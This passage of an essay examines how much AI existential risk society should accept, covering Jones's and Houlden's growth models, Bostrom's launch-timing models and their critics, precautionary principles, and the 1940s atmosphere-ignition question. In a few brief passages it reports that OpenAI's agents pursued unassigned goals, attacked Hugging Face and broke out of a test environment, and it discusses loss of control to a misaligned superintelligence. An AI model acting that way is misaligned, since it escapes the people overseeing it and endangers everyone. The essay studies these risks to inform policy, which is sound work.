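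Nearly all of the 29% comes from medicine. If mortality halved while growth stayed at 2%, the acceptable risk would still be about 26%. The result therefore depends heavily on Jones's premise that only the dangerous kind of AI can deliver the benefits. If safer, specialised tools, of the sort Aguirre wants to keep, could halve mortality on their own, the dangerous system would add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would drop to about 4.3%. If the tools achieved half of the reduction in mortality, the acceptable risk would be about 18%.

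*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI capable of replacing human labour would eventually drive nearly all innovation, so pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. This is a good argument against stopping all AI. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence that still allows medical AI, though nobody knows how far medical AI could advance without more general systems.

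### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

Jones's first model exaggerates the loss from stopping AI because it assumes the economy doesn't grow without it. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension, which shares the main title of Jones's paper, *The AI Dilemma*, lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the accepted chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. In another of Houlden's cases, growth without AI makes it best never to start using AI.

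Jones mentions but does not model the possibility that society might do better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden tested a six-month pause that reduces a 1% yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30% a year. In most cases the delay lost more value than the added safety gained. The pause was worthwhile only when utility levelled off slowly and either the planner discounted the future very little or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while typical losses were around 0.4%.

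Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for every year of waiting. He originally found that the planner would pause only if the risk fell quickly and either utility levelled off slowly or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that the code had mistakenly settled on local optima, choices that were better than close alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, the planner pauses in more cases. The post still contains the old table, whose results against pausing are unreliable.

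Jones's second model offers a simpler test of whether to delay AI. With γ = 2 and AI that would raise growth to 10%, halve mortality and carry a one-time extinction risk of 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5% or less. If AI brought only growth and the risk were 4%, a fall to 3.9% would be enough. A reduction of half a percentage point a year is modest, but nobody has shown that safety research can achieve it.

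### What safety is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks how much of its income society should give up to make AI safer. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety so that the last dollar spent on each is equally valuable. There is a single risk of extinction, which occurs after ten years. Jones sets it at 1% and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

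That is a lot of money to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, but it follows from the value of life. When the risk would occur, the average American's remaining years would still be worth about 120 years of consumption, so a 1% chance of losing them is worth 1.2 years of GDP. By the same reasoning, people alive today should be willing to give up roughly 1.2 years of GDP for a halt that removed the whole 1% risk, even if they had no concern for later generations.

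Because the inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% along with the other main inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The least certain input is how much spending reduces the risk. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his main case, the best amount would be zero under a rough version of his formula.

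Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. The gap is unsurprising, because no planner decides for everyone. Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that AI companies do not bear the risks they impose on the rest of humanity. A company that applied the stopping rule to its own gains and losses would count its share of the growth but leave out most of the possible deaths, so it would stop much later than the planner. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety.

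### People not yet born

Jones's spending figures leave out future generations. When he adds as many future people as are alive today, the best level of spending in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. His second growth model includes people not yet born but discounts their welfare, and a smaller discount can move the answer in either direction.

If γ = 2, AI delivers infinite consumption and mortality stays the same, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The model fixes the birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives enormous weight to those extra people.

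Other ways of counting give very different limits on the acceptable risk for the same medical advance. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. Houlden separates the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which society discounts later generations. In one of his examples, where people discount their own later years at 1% a year, the limit is 25%.

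Counting extra people as compensation for the risk leads to stranger results. If AI makes the population grow at a rate n, the stopping rule becomes

u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/(δ − n).

A 2% yearly risk of extinction with 1% population growth then counts as a risk of only 1%. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs AI for 40 years, as before, but the true chance of extinction over that time is 55%. If the population growth rate is at least as high as the yearly risk, the planner never has a reason to stop. harsimony tried to avoid this by giving additional people less weight as the population grows. When AI doubled population growth from 1% to 2%, the acceptable risk was 52% if everyone counted equally, and 36% or 8% under two formulas that gave additional people less weight.

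Jones also concedes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and in the model a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever. A real population could recover from such a loss within a few generations, but not from extinction. A planner who took this into account would accept less risk than Jones's figures allow.

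## Present lives, future lives and how long to wait

How much risk humanity should accept, and how long it should wait for the risk to fall, depends on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, everyone who might ever live counts, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad because of what it does to particular people, which in this debate usually means those already alive. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the impersonal view and concludes that safety is worth almost any delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people now alive and finds that the best delay is often a few years or none.

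### The impersonal view

*Astronomical Waste* argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars, which will shine for billions of years, to support enormous numbers of people. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in getting there loses trillions of possible lives. He still concludes that avoiding extinction matters more than hurrying, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay loses only a tiny part of it.

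Suppose a good future would last a billion years, all equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth 1% of those years, or 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

This is an exchange rate, and nobody proposes waiting that long. Humanity runs background risk while it waits, and Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this against the transition risk. In a simple version, transition risk p falls at a rate r, background risk is b a year, and success with AI removes the background risk. Another year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about rp. It costs b(1 − p), the chance that some other catastrophe destroys a humanity that would have come through the transition. The planner should stop waiting when the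 two are equal, which happens at

p = b/(b + r).

If background risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk falls by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), the planner launches superintelligence when transition risk reaches about 0.9%. If transition risk starts at 10%, that takes about 22 years.

The impersonal view has its own critics. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström repeats a warning from his 2016 book, where he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally. A government that did so could sacrifice 100 million people for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

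### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom's 2026 paper begins with the 170,000 people who die every day. Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to having dangerous heart surgery, because the patient will die without the surgery.

The simplest version of his model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, L₁ the number they would have with it, and x the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

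(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For L₁ he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also improved, so that each year after the launch were worth two of today's, this limit would rise to 66.7% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

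### Waiting for safer systems

A real planner could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and the transition risk falls by a constant percentage each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points, but 2.5% of people die before the launch and lose a 50% chance of a very long life, an average loss of 1.25 points per person. The planner should therefore wait. If the risk is 10%, waiting a year lowers it by 1 point and the average loss is 2.25 points, so the planner should launch now.

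The exact rule is to launch once the transition risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch. This is almost the impersonal rule. The main difference is that waiting now exposes each person to a 2.5% yearly chance of death, instead of exposing humanity to a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. If risk falls by 10% a year, a planner who counts only the living launches at a transition risk of 18.6%, about twenty times the impersonal planner's 0.9%.

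These are the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a selection of starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
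| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If it improves fast, the work is soon done, and if it barely improves, people die waiting for nothing. At a starting risk of 10%, the median in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the planner launches at once unless research can cut the risk by more than about 20% a year. (The paper also prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but its own formula gives about 31.)

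Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that every year of life is equally valuable. He first discounts future years at 3% a year, which favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add far more than the value of the next few decades. Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favours launching sooner. Finally, he lets extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although it gives them the same number of years on average as refusing. He models this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which works like Jones's γ but applies to years of life instead of consumption.

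In the table below, each row adds one change to the row above. The second column, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if the only choice is now or never. The other columns give his figures for the best length of time to wait when risk falls by 10% a year.

| Model | Now-or-never limit | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
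| Discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 97% figure is therefore sensitive to discounting, and an ordinary discount rate more than halves it. The waits change much less, at least when safety improves by 10% a year. When safety improves by only 1% a year and the starting risk is 80%, discounting lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76. The risk at launch also stays high. In the last row, a planner who starts at 50% or 80% risk launches with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

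### The old, the ill and the poor

These averages don't show how people's interests conflict. A healthy 20-year-old would lose little from a 20-year wait, but most 80-year-olds would not survive it. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so Bostrom argues that they should generally prefer an earlier date. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society is also earlier.

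This argument depends on who counts as worst off. If anyone who reaches 70 has already had a full life, it is the young who could miss out, and the best wait becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

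### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Because nobody can launch a superintelligence today, Bostrom splits the wait into the time before a system is ready and a pause between readiness and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In his scenarios, risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years, falling at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and then 25% a year for one year. It then falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that.

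This is the reasoning behind his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before deployment. In one example, a system is five years away, and its starting risk of 50% falls by 5% a year until it arrives. If the planner cannot change the arrival date, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years after the system arrives and launch at a risk of about 20%. If the planner can speed up development, the best choice is to build the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at about 26%. The planner accepts six more points of extinction risk to save five years, in which about 12% of the people now alive would have died. An impersonal planner would still pause before launch but would not speed up development, because avoiding six points of extinction risk is worth far more than saving five years.

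Bostrom's schedule is a guess, and it largely determines the results. Many of the best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumes that progress slows. If work on a finished system were no more productive than work on today's models, there would be much less reason to rush to build one. A late pause also protects people only if researchers can study the system safely, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment.

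Bostrom also varies the death rate during the pause. For a system that is ready now with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if other medical advances had already cut the death rate to the level he expects after a launch. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it would grow to about 15 years. But weaker AI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause from an 80% starting risk would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

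In a last version, the planner no longer knows the starting risk. It considers seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely and runs a safety test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner launches systems that keep passing sooner. Testing improves the expected result in every scenario, but only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

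Bostrom says that none of this amounts to a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to counting only the living

One critic bases an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the go/no-go rule, launching at a risk of almost 97% is then no worse than certainly killing almost 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the launch is worse, because the survivors of the killing could rebuild.

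Bostrom answered that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that his later models account for more of what matters. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery leaves some people with far more than others. The first reply deals with the 97%, but the critic can make the same comparison with the 21% risk at launch in the fuller model. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also weak here, because the exercise is about a planner who decides to launch.

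A second objection is that living people care about more than how long they themselves will live. They also want their children to flourish and humanity to survive. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. The paper suggests that the two roughly cancel out. That may be true within families now alive, but it leaves out grandchildren not yet born. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in an impersonal analysis, which he had set aside for future work that might never happen. He also said he would defend the person-affecting view only as a possible part of a more complicated view, not as the correct one.

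Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait considerably. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come after them. In the simplest timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait could then grow from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 10%, the planner could wait more than six years instead of launching at once, which would halve the risk.

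Whether people have such a concern is hard to establish. Bostrom points out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and that they leave debts to their successors. Another commenter took falling birth rates as a sign that most people give little weight to posterity. But caring less about future people than about present ones is very different from not caring whether any exist. Governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, which would be pointless if they cared only about people now alive.

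Häggström makes a related complaint, that the model substitutes well-being for what people actually want. He thinks that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would wonder whether the questioner was in their right mind. He considers it paternalistic to override that reaction on the ground that people misunderstand their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent. His most personal criticism is that Bostrom can disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations, although he chose to publish these calculations and postpone the impersonal ones.

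Bostrom defends his method by saying that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, as he did for the impersonal view in 2003. That is fair, but the paper's summary compares superintelligence to surgery without adding that the comparison holds only if future generations don't count, because human extinction, unlike a patient's death, would also prevent those generations from existing.

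The 1,400-year lifespan is another weak point. Bostrom concedes that he picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He adds that the fuller models depend on it much less, and the arithmetic supports this. With a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with an infinite lifespan raises the now-or-never limit only from 44% to 45%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 15% at the same discount rate.

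The model also assumes that everyone would receive the new treatments, and that people would otherwise keep dying at today's rate. Several readers asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. He agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but he tests it only as a variation and gives it no probability. A critic of AI could therefore accept his method and still argue for funding research on ageing first.

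A failed launch could also leave people alive under permanent oppression, and the model doesn't account for outcomes worse than death. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### Whether AI successors would count

Some utilitarians dispute the assumption, behind the impersonal case for delay, that the future would lose nearly all its value if AI destroyed humanity. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build one of their own. If those systems were conscious, or had preferences that mattered morally, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their lives. On this argument, the usual case for delay depends on giving humans special weight because of their species, which utilitarianism does not do.

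Its proponents compare replacement by AI to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. They agree that the death of everyone now alive would be terrible. But if the future would be about as good either way, the remaining question is whether a delay would prevent more deaths among living people than it caused. Suppose that a ten-year pause cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, and that without the pause AI would have prevented every death in that decade. The pause would spare each person a 1% chance of being killed by AI, while about 680 million people, some 8% of humanity, died of other causes. The assumption that AI would prevent every death is far too optimistic, because treatments take years to test and distribute. But if it were true, a pause would have to lower the risk by almost a percentage point a year to be worthwhile.

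Critics answer that nobody knows whether AI systems will be conscious, whereas human lives certainly have value. The proponents reply that an AI civilisation could be better than a human one as well as worse, so ignorance is no reason to favour humans. This reply works only if the better and worse possibilities balance almost exactly. If an AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one on average, human extinction would lose 1% of the value of the future. If that future lasted a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

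There is some reason to expect the average to be lower. Children inherit many of their parents' values through biology and culture, while an AI system that killed its makers would not share one of their most important values. The proponents point out that AI's values would not be random because developers train it on human writing, but the same training would have produced the system that killed everyone.

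Delay also need not prevent AI lives from existing. People who waited until they could build superintelligence safely might still create conscious AI, and they would have had more time to learn what makes such lives go well. If a careful launch is even slightly likelier than a hurried one to produce good AI lives, then for a utilitarian who cares about those lives, the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* again favours waiting.

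People who are not utilitarians can value the survival of humanity for its own sake. The proponents test this view with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone has two brutal years and a painful death, after which a new population of humans takes over. Most people would probably choose the first, so they do not value the survival of the species above everything else. But in this example humanity survives only if every living person suffers two years of misery and a painful death, and a pause in AI development would require a much smaller sacrifice.

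## Deciding without agreed probabilities, and who may accept the risk

Jones and Bostrom calculate how much risk is worth taking, but their limits help only someone who knows whether the real risk exceeds them. Informed people's estimates of that risk range from near zero to near certainty. Since the economist Frank Knight's work in 1921, decision theorists have distinguished risk, where the chooser knows the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where the chooser knows what might happen but not how likely it is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years.

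### How far a rough range can go

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Sunstein recommends "breakeven analysis", which means finding the probability at which the decision would change and checking whether the whole range falls on one side of it. In Jones's second model, AI that speeds up growth and halves mortality is worth a one-time extinction risk of up to 29% if γ is 2. A planner who was sure the risk was between 1% and 20% could go ahead without narrowing it further, and one who was sure it was above 30% could refuse. But published estimates fall on both sides of the limit, so the planner has to decide how much to trust the estimates on each side.

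Suppose you are 90% confident in sceptics who put the risk at 0.1%, and give a 10% chance to pessimists who put it at 90%. Your own estimate should then be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 90% ≈ 9.1%.

That is about ninety times the sceptics' figure and well above the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth alone. The planner would refuse if the pessimists had more than about a 5% chance of being right, so finding the sceptics more convincing is not enough to justify accepting the risk.

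The weights in this average are guesses too. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the probabilities then depend on how you divide the possibilities. Catastrophe gets 50% if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", but 33% if you split that alternative into great prosperity and modest progress. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that there is a problem, since we can treat people as if they put a probability on every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds.

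### Maximin and option value

The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no odds. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks wise.

Maximin ranks halting and continuing AI development equally if the worst outcome of both is human extinction. Continuing could end in extinction, but humanity could also die out during a halt, through nuclear war or an engineered plague. The ranking stays equal even if one option makes extinction far more likely. Maximin favours a halt only if the chooser leaves out the other dangers, or if AI could do something worse than extinction, such as keeping people alive under permanent oppression.

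Maximin is also too cautious for general use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, but choosing it gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

Option value is another reason for caution. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered developments that permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more later should count the loss of flexibility against going ahead now. For example, a planner who puts off flooding a canyon to make a reservoir can still flood it next year, but can't restore the canyon after flooding it.

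Some invented numbers show how this applies to AI. Suppose that a safe system would be worth 1, a catastrophe would be worth −5, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Building now is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Suppose also that a pause would lose a tenth of the benefits. If it revealed whether the system is dangerous, and nobody would build a dangerous one, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about twice as much as building now. If the pause revealed nothing and developers then built the system anyway, waiting would be worth 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, less than building now. Waiting is therefore better only if people learn from it and are willing to act on what they learn.

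Halting AI development would cause permanent losses, since some people would die waiting for treatments, even though governments can lift a halt, at least on paper. Developing superintelligence looks irreversible too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Calling AI irreversible is therefore not enough to justify a halt. The case for waiting is that extinction would rule out every later choice, whereas the losses from a pause, however terrible for the people concerned, would leave humanity able to choose again.

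Option value may also support a measure short of a halt. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) advises regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, that could mean giving governments the legal power and technical means to stop large training runs at short notice, while letting them continue for now. This would be much cheaper than a halt. But it would fail if the point of no return came without warning, or if the people in charge saw the warning and carried on.

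### The precautionary argument for a halt

The best-known precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That takes away an excuse for inaction, but it does not tell anyone to stop anything. In 2006, Gardiner proposed a version for catastrophes that does tell people what to do. He would apply maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. Applied to AI, they yield this argument for a halt:

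1. Further development could realistically cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody has reliable odds for that catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe would be unacceptable, whatever else AI might bring.
4. People care relatively little about what superintelligence could add to the life they can secure without it.
5. A halt would avoid the catastrophe without creating a comparable danger.

The requirement that the danger be realistic rules out imaginary threats. Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the subject all seem to accept it, though they agree on little else. Loss of control over AI passes most reasonable tests of realism. Many specialists take it seriously, and OpenAI's agents have already pursued goals that nobody gave them and broken out of a test environment. A strict sceptic could still object that no machine has come close to overpowering humanity.

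Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if the odds were bad because we don't know them. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when we know the odds. If the case for a halt rests on ambiguity aversion, it weakens as estimates converge, even if they converge on 5%, whereas if it rests on risk avoidance, a 5% risk may still be far too high.

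The claim that people care little about the gains is the hardest to defend. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases would mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Jones's results support the claim for money but not for medicine, which a 75-year-old with cancer would care about a great deal. With γ at 2, halving mortality justifies a far larger risk than even infinite consumption does.

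Defenders of the argument have two replies. The first, which the encyclopedia attributes to Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That is plausible for extinction, though people who count only those now alive may disagree, since they accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits every day. The second is to limit the ban to superintelligence and leave medical AI alone, which would make the claim easier to accept.

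Sunstein himself advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would lose by following maximin. He thinks regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. For AI, extinction is plainly much worse than a lost decade of growth, so the disagreement is mainly about how much we would lose by halting development.

### When halting is dangerous too

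A halt might also lead to catastrophe. A less careful company or a dictatorship could build superintelligence first, or a plague could strike that only advanced AI would have stopped. If precaution forbids any act that might end in catastrophe, it forbids both continuing and halting. Sunstein made this objection to precaution in general in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), arguing that regulation creates risks of its own, so a strong precautionary principle rules out every choice, including doing nothing.

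A simple table shows the difficulty, with invented values in which a catastrophe counts as −1,000.

| Choice | If AI would escape control | If AI would be safe | If only AI could stop a plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Maximin favours a halt if the last column is left out, but gives no answer if it is included, because the worst outcomes are then equal. Some theorists prefer minimax regret, which works out how far each option could fall short of the best alternative and chooses the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. The largest regret is 1,000 from building and 1,010 from halting, so this rule narrowly favours building. It would do so even if loss of control were a million times more likely than the plague, so it is not a reliable guide here.

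According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires any version of the precautionary principle to be consistent, meaning that it must not rule out the precaution it supports. If weak evidence of danger is enough to forbid both building AI and halting its development, the standard of evidence must rise until the principle no longer forbids both. Steel also requires efficiency, meaning that people should choose the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test.

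These requirements affect some halts more than others. If one country stops alone, there is a realistic danger that a rival will overtake it, since the mechanism is known and competitors are motivated. That objection has little force against a joint halt that everyone observes. The plague is also a realistic danger, but it counts against a halt only if superintelligence would arrive in time to stop it and weaker medical tools would not. Nobody has shown either. The efficiency requirement counts against the most sweeping proposals, because precaution gives no reason to prefer a prohibition if mandatory testing or pacing would be as safe.

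A defender of the halt can add that a rival's superintelligence would not be a new kind of catastrophe, because if it escaped control, humanity would end up where it might have ended up without the halt. The halt then matters only if it changes the likelihood of that outcome, which a rule without probabilities does not take into account. The precautionary argument therefore needs at least a rough judgement that continuing is more likely than halting to end in catastrophe. This judgement is much easier to make than an estimate of either risk. A doctor may not know a patient's chance of dying with or without an operation, but may still have good grounds for thinking that one is larger.

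*There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do. Its examples come from navigation, where crews rely on a collection of practices. A halt may likewise be only one of many measures that make up caution about AI, along with isolating test systems and releasing AI in stages.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists have had to consider before whether their work could end the world. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley to study the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy from fusion would heat more air, and if the reaction sustained itself, it would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen, because the hot air would lose energy too quickly.

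Oppenheimer still took the question to Arthur Compton, who supervised the work. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled agreeing with him that nobody should make the bomb unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. He wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take a chance on ending humanity. Three years later, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her in an interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been greater than about three in a million.

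It isn't clear that anyone used this three-in-a-million threshold at the time. Bethe later insisted that the physicists had never assigned a probability, because the event was impossible. The figure is still useful for comparison. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1942, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, a small number compared with the war's death toll. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% in the 2024 survey is more than 30,000 times as high as the threshold.

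The best-known written analysis dates from August 1946, a year after the United States exploded its first three bombs. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen could produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily, and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable.

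Only a small circle of physicists and officials discussed the danger. Robert Serber, who attended the Berkeley meetings, recalled that a document mentioning it reached Washington and that officials kept asking about it afterwards. The public and nearly all of Congress did not know that the bomb project existed. A 1943 agreement required the United States to get Britain's consent before using the bomb, but most of the world had no formal say.

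The comparison with AI fails because the physicists were investigating one mechanism under known laws. When they lacked a measurement, they could substitute the worst value that physics allowed and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can do this for superintelligence, which has no equivalent of the radiation loss, a quantity that must exceed the danger whatever the designers do. Forecasters have to guess how an unbuilt system would behave, how fast it would improve and how people would respond. The physicists' answer also held for every later test of the same kind, whereas each new AI system may differ from the last.

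Even physics calculations can be wrong. In 1954, the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. A calculated risk of three in a million can therefore be trusted only as far as the calculation is likely to be right.

Compton's allocation of the burden of proof carries over to AI. He required the builders to show that the bomb was safe, instead of requiring worried colleagues to show that it was dangerous. According to the encyclopedia, such a rule requires a technology's proponents only to meet a set standard, although critics of precaution often take it to demand absolute certainty. The burden also affects what people find out, according to the same entry. If a company may build until someone proves harm, it has a reason not to study the dangers. Requiring it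 to demonstrate safety before building gives it a reason to study them.

### Consent

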